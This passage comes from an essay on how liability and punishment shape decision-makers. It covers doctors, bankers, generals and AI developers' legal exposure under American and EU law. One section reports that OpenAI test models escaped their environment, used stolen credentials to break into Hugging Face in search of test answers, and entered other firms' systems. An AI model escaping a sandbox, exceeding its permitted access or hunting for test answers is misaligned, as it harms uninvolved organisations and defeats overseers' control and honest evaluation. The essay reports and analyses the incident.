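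In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used these rules to separate the effect of liability from other differences. Soldiers may need different care from their families, and military hospitals may treat everyone differently from civilian hospitals. But if soldiers receive unusually little treatment compared with their families only in the hospitals where they cannot sue, liability is a plausible reason. Patients' choice of hospital could still bias this comparison, so Frakes and Gruber also studied bases where the military closed the hospital, which forced soldiers to go elsewhere.

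The study found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Soldiers are mostly young and healthy, so few of them die or suffer serious complications, and a small increase in harm would be difficult to detect. The result supports the claim that some of the extra care was wasteful, but it doesn't show that patients in general would be safe if they lost the right to sue.

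Doctors in military hospitals did not face large personal bills even when patients could sue, because such claims are against the government. They risked an investigation and a mark on their professional record. Insurance usually protects civilian doctors from large bills as well. If such limited exposure changes treatment, then doctors must care about the trouble and shame of a lawsuit, which insurance does not remove.

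Liability doesn't always lead to more treatment, however. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied millions of American births. Complications and the use of procedures such as caesarean sections rose in states that capped damages for pain and suffering, but fell in states that stopped making one defendant pay for harm that others had caused. The second reform tied what a doctor owed more closely to the doctor's own share of the blame. Because an unnecessary operation can also lead to a lawsuit, liability may restrain doctors who are inclined to operate too readily.

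### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain tried to increase the personal exposure of bankers after the crisis. Several banks had needed rescue, yet regulators struggled to hold anyone at the top responsible, partly because so many people and committees had shared each decision. In 2013 a parliamentary commission recommended assigning each important responsibility to a named person. The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and was later extended to insurers and most other financial companies.

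Under the regime, a bank must give its regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original plan would have required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this requirement before the regime began. Companies must also certify each year that less senior staff whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them.

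Parliament also made it a crime for senior managers to cause a bank to fail through reckless decisions, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Nobody is known to have been prosecuted for it.

A fine under the regime is harder to pass on than damages in an ordinary lawsuit. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial companies treat customers and markets, forbids companies to pay or insure against the fines it imposes on their employees. Insurance can still cover the cost of a manager's legal defence.

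Regulators have used these powers sparingly against bank executives. In 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, fined the head of Barclays, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not properly checking that a supplier was ready for a 2018 computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2025 a tribunal upheld an FCA ban on Staley over a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and set his fine at about £1.1 million.

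None of these cases involved reckless lending or trading, so they show little about whether the regime deters the risks that caused the crisis. A small number of penalties could mean that managers have become careful, or that regulators find it hard to prove what reasonable steps would have been.

Most companies surveyed for the PRA's 2020 evaluation thought the regime had improved behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and a manager who keeps better records may not be taking fewer risks. A stronger test would compare banks under the regime with similar banks outside it. Because the regime applied to all banks at once, while other new rules required them to hold more capital, researchers cannot easily isolate its effect.

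By 2025 the government was more worried about the regime's cost. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports that many companies wanted to simplify the regime without losing its benefits. Regulators made a first set of changes in April 2026, including lighter rules on criminal record checks and references. Most took effect that month, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026).

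The regulators proposed larger cuts on 22 October 2026. The cuts would end formal certification for about 139,000 people and, by the FCA's estimate, save companies £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Fewer senior managers would need approval before starting work, and for some posts the company would only have to notify the FCA.

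These proposals affect who can get a job in finance more than what happens to senior managers who do their jobs badly. Who gets hired could still influence how much risk banks take. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that relying on companies to notify the regulator could let unsuitable people through. If the threat of a fine deters cautious managers more than reckless ones, checks on who is appointed matter as much as the fine.

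## Punishing bad outcomes or punishing bad decisions

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a manager who took reasonable steps to prevent a large loss can't be fined just because it happened. This is process accountability, which judges people by how they made a decision, whereas outcome accountability judges them by the result. Rulers mostly face outcome accountability, since a ruler whose careless plan succeeds is unlikely to be overthrown for it.

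When luck affects results, punishing bad outcomes and punishing bad decisions can mean punishing very different people. Suppose a sound plan succeeds 80% of the time and a reckless one 30%. If 90 leaders choose the sound plan and 10 choose the reckless one, on average 18 sound plans and 7 reckless ones will fail. If every failure is punished, 18 of the 25 people punished will have decided well, while three reckless leaders will go unpunished and may even be praised for their boldness.

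Punishing bad outcomes still discourages recklessness, because reckless plans fail more often. If a reckless plan fails 70% of the time and a sound one 20%, a penalty of 20 for failure averages 14 for the reckless plan and 4 for the sound one. But the penalty can also discourage sound plans, because doing nothing may carry no penalty. If the sound plan's success is worth 4 to the leader personally, the average gain is 3.2, which is less than the expected penalty of 4. The leader then does nothing, even if the plan would have been good for everyone else.

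Rare disasters cause the opposite problem. A policy with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 95% chance of running for five years without one. If it does, anyone who judges only by results will think it is safe.

### Generals who ignore what they know

*Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009) uses a formal model to show how fear of punishment can make an expert's knowledge useless. A general has to decide whether to attack, which is a good idea half the time. A competent general can tell when, while an incompetent one has to guess. Nobody, including the general himself, knows whether he is competent. Defending keeps the army where it is and reveals nothing about his ability, but the result of an attack changes the ruler's opinion of him. The ruler then chooses between him and a replacement based on who seems more likely to be competent, and cannot credibly promise to do otherwise.

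For example, suppose the ruler thinks the general is 60% likely to be competent and the replacement 50%. A well-timed attack succeeds 70% of the time and a badly timed one 30%. The general believes this is a good moment to attack. Given the doubts about his competence, he has an 80% chance of being right, so an attack would succeed 62% of the time. If it fails, the ruler's confidence in him should fall from 60% to 47%. That is lower than the replacement's 50%, so the general loses the command he would have kept by not attacking.

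Suppose the general values victory at 10 and defeat at −10, and an attack has a 38% risk of failure. Before any punishment, the expected value of attacking is 2.4. If dismissal means a comfortable retirement, a loss of 2, the risk of failure adds an expected loss of about 0.8, and he attacks. If dismissal means prison, a loss of 100, the same risk adds an expected loss of 38, and he defends even though he expects an attack to succeed.

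By contrast, a general whom the ruler trusts less than his likely replacement is certain to lose his command if he stays put, but attacking might save him. If dismissal means prison or death, he attacks even when he thinks the moment is wrong.

| Ruler's opinion of the general | What the general thinks best | Mild punishment | Severe punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the replacement | Attack | Attacks | Defends |
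| Better than the replacement | Defend | Defends | Defends |
| Worse than the replacement | Attack | Attacks | Attacks |
| Worse than the replacement | Defend | Defends | Attacks |

When punishment is severe, the general's knowledge has no effect on his actions. The model may also explain why one defeat can lead to another. Generals who were too cautious become reckless once the ruler loses confidence in them, much like leaders who gamble for resurrection.

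Kedziora and Stone think this helps explain why democracies win more of their wars, since the rule of law protects the generals they dismiss. They had not yet tested the idea statistically, and relied on a comparison of Churchill and Hitler. Churchill dismissed two commanders in North Africa he found too cautious, Archibald Wavell in 1941 and Claude Auchinleck in 1942. Both later held high office in India. Auchinleck felt safe enough to refuse an offensive that Churchill wanted in September 1941. But Wavell had given in to similar pressure in June 1941 and launched an attack, which failed, despite his doubts about his tanks. Even a ruler who threatens nothing worse than dismissal can therefore override a general's judgment.

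Hitler dismissed several of his most successful generals in the winter of 1941 when they wanted to retreat from exposed positions, and he stripped one of them, Erich Hoepner, of his rank and pension. A year later, Friedrich Paulus's staff urged him to break out of Stalingrad, but he obeyed an order to stand fast and lost his whole army. This fits the model, but Hitler treated many other dismissed generals gently. Gerd von Rundstedt, for example, had another major command within months. Obedience may also explain Paulus's decision just as well as fear. Kedziora and Stone also acknowledge that Erwin Rommel is a striking counterexample, because he took great risks and ignored orders without being punished.

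### Admiral Byng and the generals of Arginusae

In 1756 Admiral John Byng fought an indecisive battle against the French fleet off Minorca, then a British possession, and sailed back to Gibraltar. The island's garrison surrendered soon afterwards. A court martial cleared Byng of cowardice but convicted him of failing to do his utmost, which carried a mandatory death sentence. The court recommended mercy, King George II refused it, and a firing squad shot Byng in March 1757. Voltaire joked in *Candide* that the English like to kill an admiral from time to time "to encourage the others".

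The court officially punished Byng for his conduct rather than for losing Minorca, but he probably would not have been tried if the island had held out. Another admiral's punishment may also have made Byng more cautious. The navy had dismissed Admiral Thomas Mathews after a failed battle off Toulon in 1744, in which he attacked before his ships were in proper formation. Off Minorca, Byng reportedly cited Mathews's misfortune as a reason to get his own ships into line before attacking.

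The historian N. A. M. Rodger argues that Byng's execution made later officers more aggressive, and the navy won many battles in the following decades. In the model, an officer who always attacks does harm because attacking is wrong half the time. But for a navy with better crews than its enemies, attacking may nearly always be right, in which case frightening officers into attacking does little harm.

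The Athenian case is harder to defend. In 406 BC an Athenian fleet beat the Spartans near the Arginusae islands, but a storm prevented the rescue of sailors from the wrecked Athenian ships. The citizens' assembly condemned all eight generals in a single vote, and the city executed the six who had come home. The generals had assigned ships to the rescue, so Athens punished them largely for the effects of the storm.

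Sparta destroyed the Athenian fleet the next year. According to the ancient historian Diodorus, the Athenian general Conon escaped but went to Cyprus because he feared the people's anger. Athens was a democracy, so democracy alone did not give its generals the security that Kedziora and Stone describe.

### People who back their own failures

Judging people by outcomes may also make them reluctant to admit a mistake. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial chief. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Everyone then saw how the divisions had performed over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other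 groups gave the previously chosen division an average of between $8 million and $10 million.

Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. It might help explain why culpable leaders keep fighting even when nobody threatens them, but the evidence that responsibility causes it is mixed. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. The sample gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

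The replication left out a step in which Staw's responsible students had to write a short justification of their first choice. If defending a decision commits people to it, the omission could have removed the effect. A later preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a web page that tracks replications of his study, also lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results.

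Some experiments find that people put more money into a failing investment when they are responsible for it. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) found that responsible people looked for the same information as everyone else but judged it in a way that favoured investing more, which partly explained why they did so. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility contributed to escalation but that people also escalated without it.

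Job insecurity seems to make people more likely to persist with a failing decision. In a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Staw, participants playing managers put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and the board had resisted the policy from the start. Although the participants did not face prison, their behavior resembles that of leaders who gamble for resurrection.

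### Does judging the process lead to better decisions?

Itamar Simonson and Staw compared ways of reducing escalation in a 1992 experiment on marketing budgets. Three of them worked:

- telling people that they would be judged on how they made the decision
- setting a minimum target in advance and changing course if the product missed it
- making a bad result less threatening to the decision-maker

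Judging people by results did not help. The third method makes failure easier to admit, so it is the laboratory equivalent of an exit option.

Process accountability may work by making people more careful with evidence, and *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that this benefit takes time to appear. It also seems to change what people learn from near misses. In experiments by Markman and Tetlock (2000), people accountable for their process put less money into investments that had succeeded but nearly failed, and more into ones that had failed but nearly succeeded.

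In a study of probability judgments by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996), people who expected to explain how they reached their judgments were better calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. People held accountable only for their accuracy did no better than people who were not held accountable, and made noisier judgments.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully and self-critically. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people decide rather than a particular result. Its views should be unknown, because people who know what an audience wants to hear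 tend to say it. People who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves mostly defend what they have already done. An inquiry after a disaster can therefore improve earlier decisions only if people expected it when they made them.

Later research found that process accountability doesn't improve every kind of judgment. Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) asked people to predict results from several clues. Process accountability helped when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others, probably because people can't easily explain those judgments.

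In a ten-month forecasting tournament, Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy (outcome accountability), their reasoning, both or neither (*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, 2017). Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge, and those accountable for both had some of the advantages of each group.

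Forecasters in a tournament answer many questions and soon learn whether they were right, so luck largely averages out. In the opening example, judging leaders by a single result would wrongly punish 20% of those with sound plans and spare 30% of the reckless ones. If each leader made ten independent decisions and was punished only if fewer than six succeeded, those error rates would fall to about 3% and 5%. Few heads of government fight even two wars, so their results are much weaker evidence of their judgment.

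### The case against judging the process

People who mean to judge a decision fairly still find it hard to ignore how it turned out. In experiments by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), students read about medical decisions, such as whether to operate on a man's heart. They rated the same decision as better when the patient survived than when he died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. Even a court that tries to judge only how a decision was made may therefore be harsher after a disaster.

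Observers can also be wrong about what a good decision looks like. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who kept investing in a project as more competent and confident than those who stopped. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that observers entrusted 29% more money to people who kept investing than to those who stopped. This trust was partly justified, since the people who kept investing later returned 15% more money. But a leader who answers to such observers has a reason to persist with a failing policy, however carefully they examine the decision.

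The most common complaint about a process standard is that directors can satisfy it with paperwork. In the Trans Union case, the court objected to the directors' haste, even though the sale price was well above the market value of the shares. Boards responded by buying more fairness opinions, in which an investment bank states that the price of a deal is fair. The company chooses and pays the bank, and part of the fee often depends on the deal going through. A fairness opinion can therefore protect directors from a lawsuit without giving them much information.

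The same can happen wherever people need evidence of care to satisfy the law. Doctors can order unnecessary scans, and companies can produce the safety documents that some AI laws require without acting on them. An inspector can easily check that a risk assessment exists, but needs expertise and access to tell whether it could have changed anyone's decision. Outcomes are harder to fake, since even an excellent report about a bridge can't hide its collapse.

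### Taking risks for other people

Two meta-analyses, which combine many earlier studies, suggest people take at most slightly more risk when someone else will bear the result. This is some evidence against the idea that insulation by itself makes people reckless. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2019), in *Do Our Risk Preferences Change When We Make Decisions for Others?*, found no reliable overall difference between choices for oneself and choices for others. Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu (2020), in *Decision Making for Others Involving Risk*, found that people took slightly more risk for others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person deciding for someone else would take more risk than a randomly chosen person deciding for themselves about 53% of the time.

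But in many of these experiments, the person deciding neither gained nor lost anything, so they had no selfish reason to gamble. In *Risking Other People's Money* (2020), Ola Andersson and colleagues studied moral hazard by offering people bonuses for taking risks on behalf of others. Many took those risks with little apparent concern for the people who might lose. The lopsided reward seems to matter much more than the fact that the money belongs to someone else.

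Cabinets and boards also make many risky decisions as groups. An early study, *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, found that male students took greater risks with real money after discussing a choice and agreeing on it. The study attributed this to shared responsibility. Later experiments found that discussion made some groups more cautious than their members had been, so shared responsibility can't be the whole explanation.

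### From students to heads of state

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers with little at stake. In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga repeats Tetlock's old complaint that laboratory studies take place in a "social vacuum", where nobody has to worry about what others will think of a decision. Accountability experiments partly fix this, but explaining a choice to a researcher for a few minutes is very different from facing a parliament or an army.

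Real politicians seem prone to the same mistakes. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that they escalated commitment more than ordinary citizens did. Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared 162 experimental results from political elites with matching results from the public and concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the differences between the two groups.

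Some evidence also comes from companies. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, studied a working organisation and found conditional support for giving later decisions about a project to someone other than the person who started it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks recognised more of their bad loans after senior managers left. New managers may have been more willing to admit their predecessors' mistakes, but they also had an incentive to exaggerate them, because recording losses early would make their own later results look better.

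These findings make it reasonable to apply the experiments to managers and elected politicians who risk embarrassment or dismissal, but the experiments are a weaker guide to rulers and generals who risk prison or death. Kedziora and Stone's model predicts that only severe punishment makes people stop using what they know, and researchers cannot ethically impose such punishment in an experiment.

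## How far AI developers and deployers are exposed to the harm they cause

Like a bank's directors, people who run AI companies can lose money, their jobs and their reputations, and they have little reason to fear a coup or execution. But a powerful AI model could do far more damage than a failed bank, and most of the damage would fall on people outside the company.

Developers and deployers differ in their exposure. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains AI models. A deployer uses a model, for example a hospital that uses one to summarise patients' records. Some companies do both. The table gives a rough outline of their exposure, mainly under American law.

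| Form of exposure | Developer's executives | Developer's shareholders | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Liable only for their own part in the wrong, and others often pay | Lose at most the value of their shares | Liable to the people it harms |
| Fines | Fines under AI safety laws fall on the company | Bear them through lower profits | Mostly outside AI safety laws, but other rules apply |
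| Prosecution | Possible, usually with proof of what they knew or intended | None for merely owning shares | Possible for staff who commit crimes |
| Dismissal | By the board, unless they control it | Not applicable | Managers can lose their jobs |
| Reputation | Can suffer, even without a lawsuit | Suffer if the share price falls | Customers may leave |
| Physical harm | About the same risk as the public | About the same risk as the public | Staff may work near the danger |

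### Lawsuits, dismissal and prosecution

An American injured by an AI system can usually sue under the same rules that cover other accidents. The injured person has to show that the company was careless or sold a defective product, and that this caused the injury. That can be hard when a model gives different answers to the same question, or when somebody else misused it. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

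Some lawsuits against AI companies also name their executives. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a Character Technologies chatbot. In October 2024 she sued the company, its two founders and Google, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his suicide and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. OpenAI denied responsibility.

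An executive named in a lawsuit may never have to pay anything. Executives are not liable for everything their company does, so the family would have to show that Altman personally took part in the wrongdoing. Even then, the company or its directors' insurance might pay.

Deployers are often easier to sue than developers, because customers deal with them directly. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. OpenAI was not a party to that case. Developers also commonly limit their liability to business customers in their standard contracts, so a small deployer may bear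 the loss from a flaw it had no way of finding.

Dismissal is a weak threat to some AI executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the other shareholders cannot force him out.

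Prosecutors have mostly focused on specific illegal content. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* concerns sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The letter cites both criminal and civil law, but it makes demands of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, without charging anyone. In February 2026 French prosecutors summoned Elon Musk, who controls xAI, for questioning in an investigation that included Grok's images. Prosecuting an executive for releasing a model that later caused an accident would be harder, because prosecutors would usually have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

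### Small fines in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law on the safety of the most capable models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report certain incidents to the state. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

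Under SB 53, companies can owe a penalty for failing to publish or report required information, making misleading statements or departing from their own plan, but not simply for causing a catastrophe. The law is therefore mainly a form of process accountability. A company that carefully followed a bad plan could cause a disaster and owe nothing under SB 53, although the victims could still sue under other laws.

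New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
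| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Victims can sue under this law | No | No | No |

The Illinois details come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also leaves a developer free to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

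These penalties are small for the companies that might have to pay them. Even for a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. California lowered the maximum proposed in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis of the bill. New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

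### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive could expose developers to much larger payments. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers face strict liability, meaning they must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The directive sets no upper limit on damages.

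It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Businesses cannot claim under it, and neither can people who have lost only money. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often cannot predict what a new model will do. A deployer that substantially modifies a system can become liable as a manufacturer, but one that merely uses it does not count as a manufacturer.

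The EU's AI Act allows fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Harm greater than the company can pay

Even if the law sets no limit on damages, a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion and learns that one of its models may be dangerous. Withdrawing the model would cost $6 billion in lost business. Keeping it running would cost nothing if all went well, but could cause $100 billion of harm, of which the company could pay at most $10 billion.

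By the threshold formula used earlier for rulers deciding on war, a company that bore all the harm would keep the model running only if its chance of escaping disaster was above 1 − 6/100, or 94%. This company can lose only $10 billion, so its threshold is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. If the chance of disaster is 50%, keeping the model running gives the company an expected loss of $5 billion, which is better than losing $6 billion for certain, but it gives everyone else an expected loss of $45 billion.

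The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People or companies are judgment-proof if they cannot pay for all the harm they cause, so the part they cannot pay for does not deter them. This is a financial form of truncated punishment, because a company that would be bankrupted by causing $10 billion of harm loses no more if it causes $100 billion. Shavell showed that under strict liability such companies take too little care and engage in too much dangerous activity.

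Liability only for carelessness can work better in one respect. Suppose a safety measure costs $1.5 billion and lowers the risk of the $100 billion disaster from 20% to 10%. The measure is well worth its cost because it prevents an expected $10 billion of harm.

| Rule | Company's expected cost without the measure | Company's expected cost with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
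| Liability only for carelessness | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |

Under strict liability, the company skips the measure because it would reduce expected damages by only $1 billion, less than the measure costs. If the law instead requires the measure and a company that adopts it owes no damages, adopting it is cheaper than skipping it. But this works only if a court can tell which precautions a careful developer would have taken, which is difficult when the technology is new.

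The largest developers can now pay far more than $10 billion. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports on OpenAI, which could in principle cover $100 billion of harm. That would return the threshold in the example to 94%. But a company's market value depends on future profits, many of which would disappear if a disaster drove customers away, and it is not money set aside for victims.

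The stakes may also grow with the company. If a developer worth $1 trillion would lose $600 billion by withdrawing its models and could cause $10 trillion of harm, the two thresholds are again 94% and 40%. But a small company that adapts a freely available model may have almost nothing to lose.

### The contest over Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that would have reduced developers' liability for the largest harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model and published a transparency report.

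A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model doing, without meaningful human involvement, something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer whose carelessness led to 100 deaths in such an incident might therefore have owed nothing, even though it could have owed damages to every family if 99 people had died.

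The bill would probably not have protected a company that knew there was an even chance of $100 billion of harm and carried on, since that would count as reckless, but the victims would have had to prove the recklessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the state of mind of whoever caused the harm. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said the bill offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

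OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer also warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. The bill would have lapsed if the federal government had adopted overlapping rules. PPC Land described this support as a change for OpenAI, which had previously put most of its effort into resisting restrictive bills.

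The evidence on doctors and bankers gives OpenAI's position some support, because fear of liability can make people withhold useful services. The argument about inconsistent rules is weaker, because it only supports having the same rule in every state, and that rule could be strict or lenient.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It backed SB 3261, which would have required safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable if a model seriously harmed a child. Anthropic would presumably have qualified for SB 3444's protection too, so a wish to avoid lawsuits doesn't easily explain its opposition, though opposing the bill may have helped its reputation.

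The Illinois Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no floor vote before the bill went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, and BillTrack50 showed no further movement by mid-July. Legislators instead passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

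### When AI agents broke into other organisations

Later that month, the question of developers' exposure arose in practice when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then found that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had reduced some of the models' usual refusals to help with hacking while it tested them.

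According to The Record, the models got out of the test environment through a flaw in software that supplied program packages. They identified Hugging Face as a likely place to find the test answers, then used stolen credentials and another unknown flaw to get in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. American law on computer break-ins generally requires intent, and courts have yet to settle how it applies when an AI agent breaks in without anyone having meant it to.

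OpenAI may still have been careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The agents had also entered other companies' systems.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach to California. The state said the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. An incident can also qualify if it causes catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The Assembly's analysis notes that legislators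 had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. A near miss can therefore go unreported even when it reveals a serious danger.

Officials found other ways to investigate. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August. The headline named Altman, but the company had to respond. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI already faced a subpoena from a coalition of 42 states, which Harvey dates to 12 June, before the breach.

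The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with later releases. It said the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is correct, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

Exposure also depends on somebody discovering the harm. Hugging Face itself noticed the break-in and made it public. If an agent broke into the systems of an organisation that never noticed, and the developer kept quiet, nobody would sue or investigate.

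Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion it had done nothing to provoke. OpenAI faced investigations, legal costs and bad publicity, but none of the measures described here penalised an executive personally. Hugging Face would have had no claim under the EU's new directive because it is a business.

The publicity may still have had an effect. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a stronger version of a law it had opposed. OpenAI may have concluded that the risks were greater than it had thought, but it may also have wanted to repair its reputation or to help write new rules that would bind its competitors too. Its request doesn't show which motive mattered most.

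### Sharing in a worldwide catastrophe

A worldwide catastrophe might leave no court to award damages and no company to pay them. But the executives who caused it would suffer too, along with their families. Kant wanted rulers to have this kind of exposure, and one might expect it to make developers at least as careful as everyone else.

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies continued to build more powerful models. Fear of extinction may have made the three leaders more careful, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

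People in the industry disagree widely about the danger. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Yann LeCun, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI would threaten humanity as preposterous. Someone who expects no catastrophe has no personal reason to guard against one, however exposed they are. The bank chiefs of 2008 apparently didn't see the crisis coming, even though they had large fortunes at stake.

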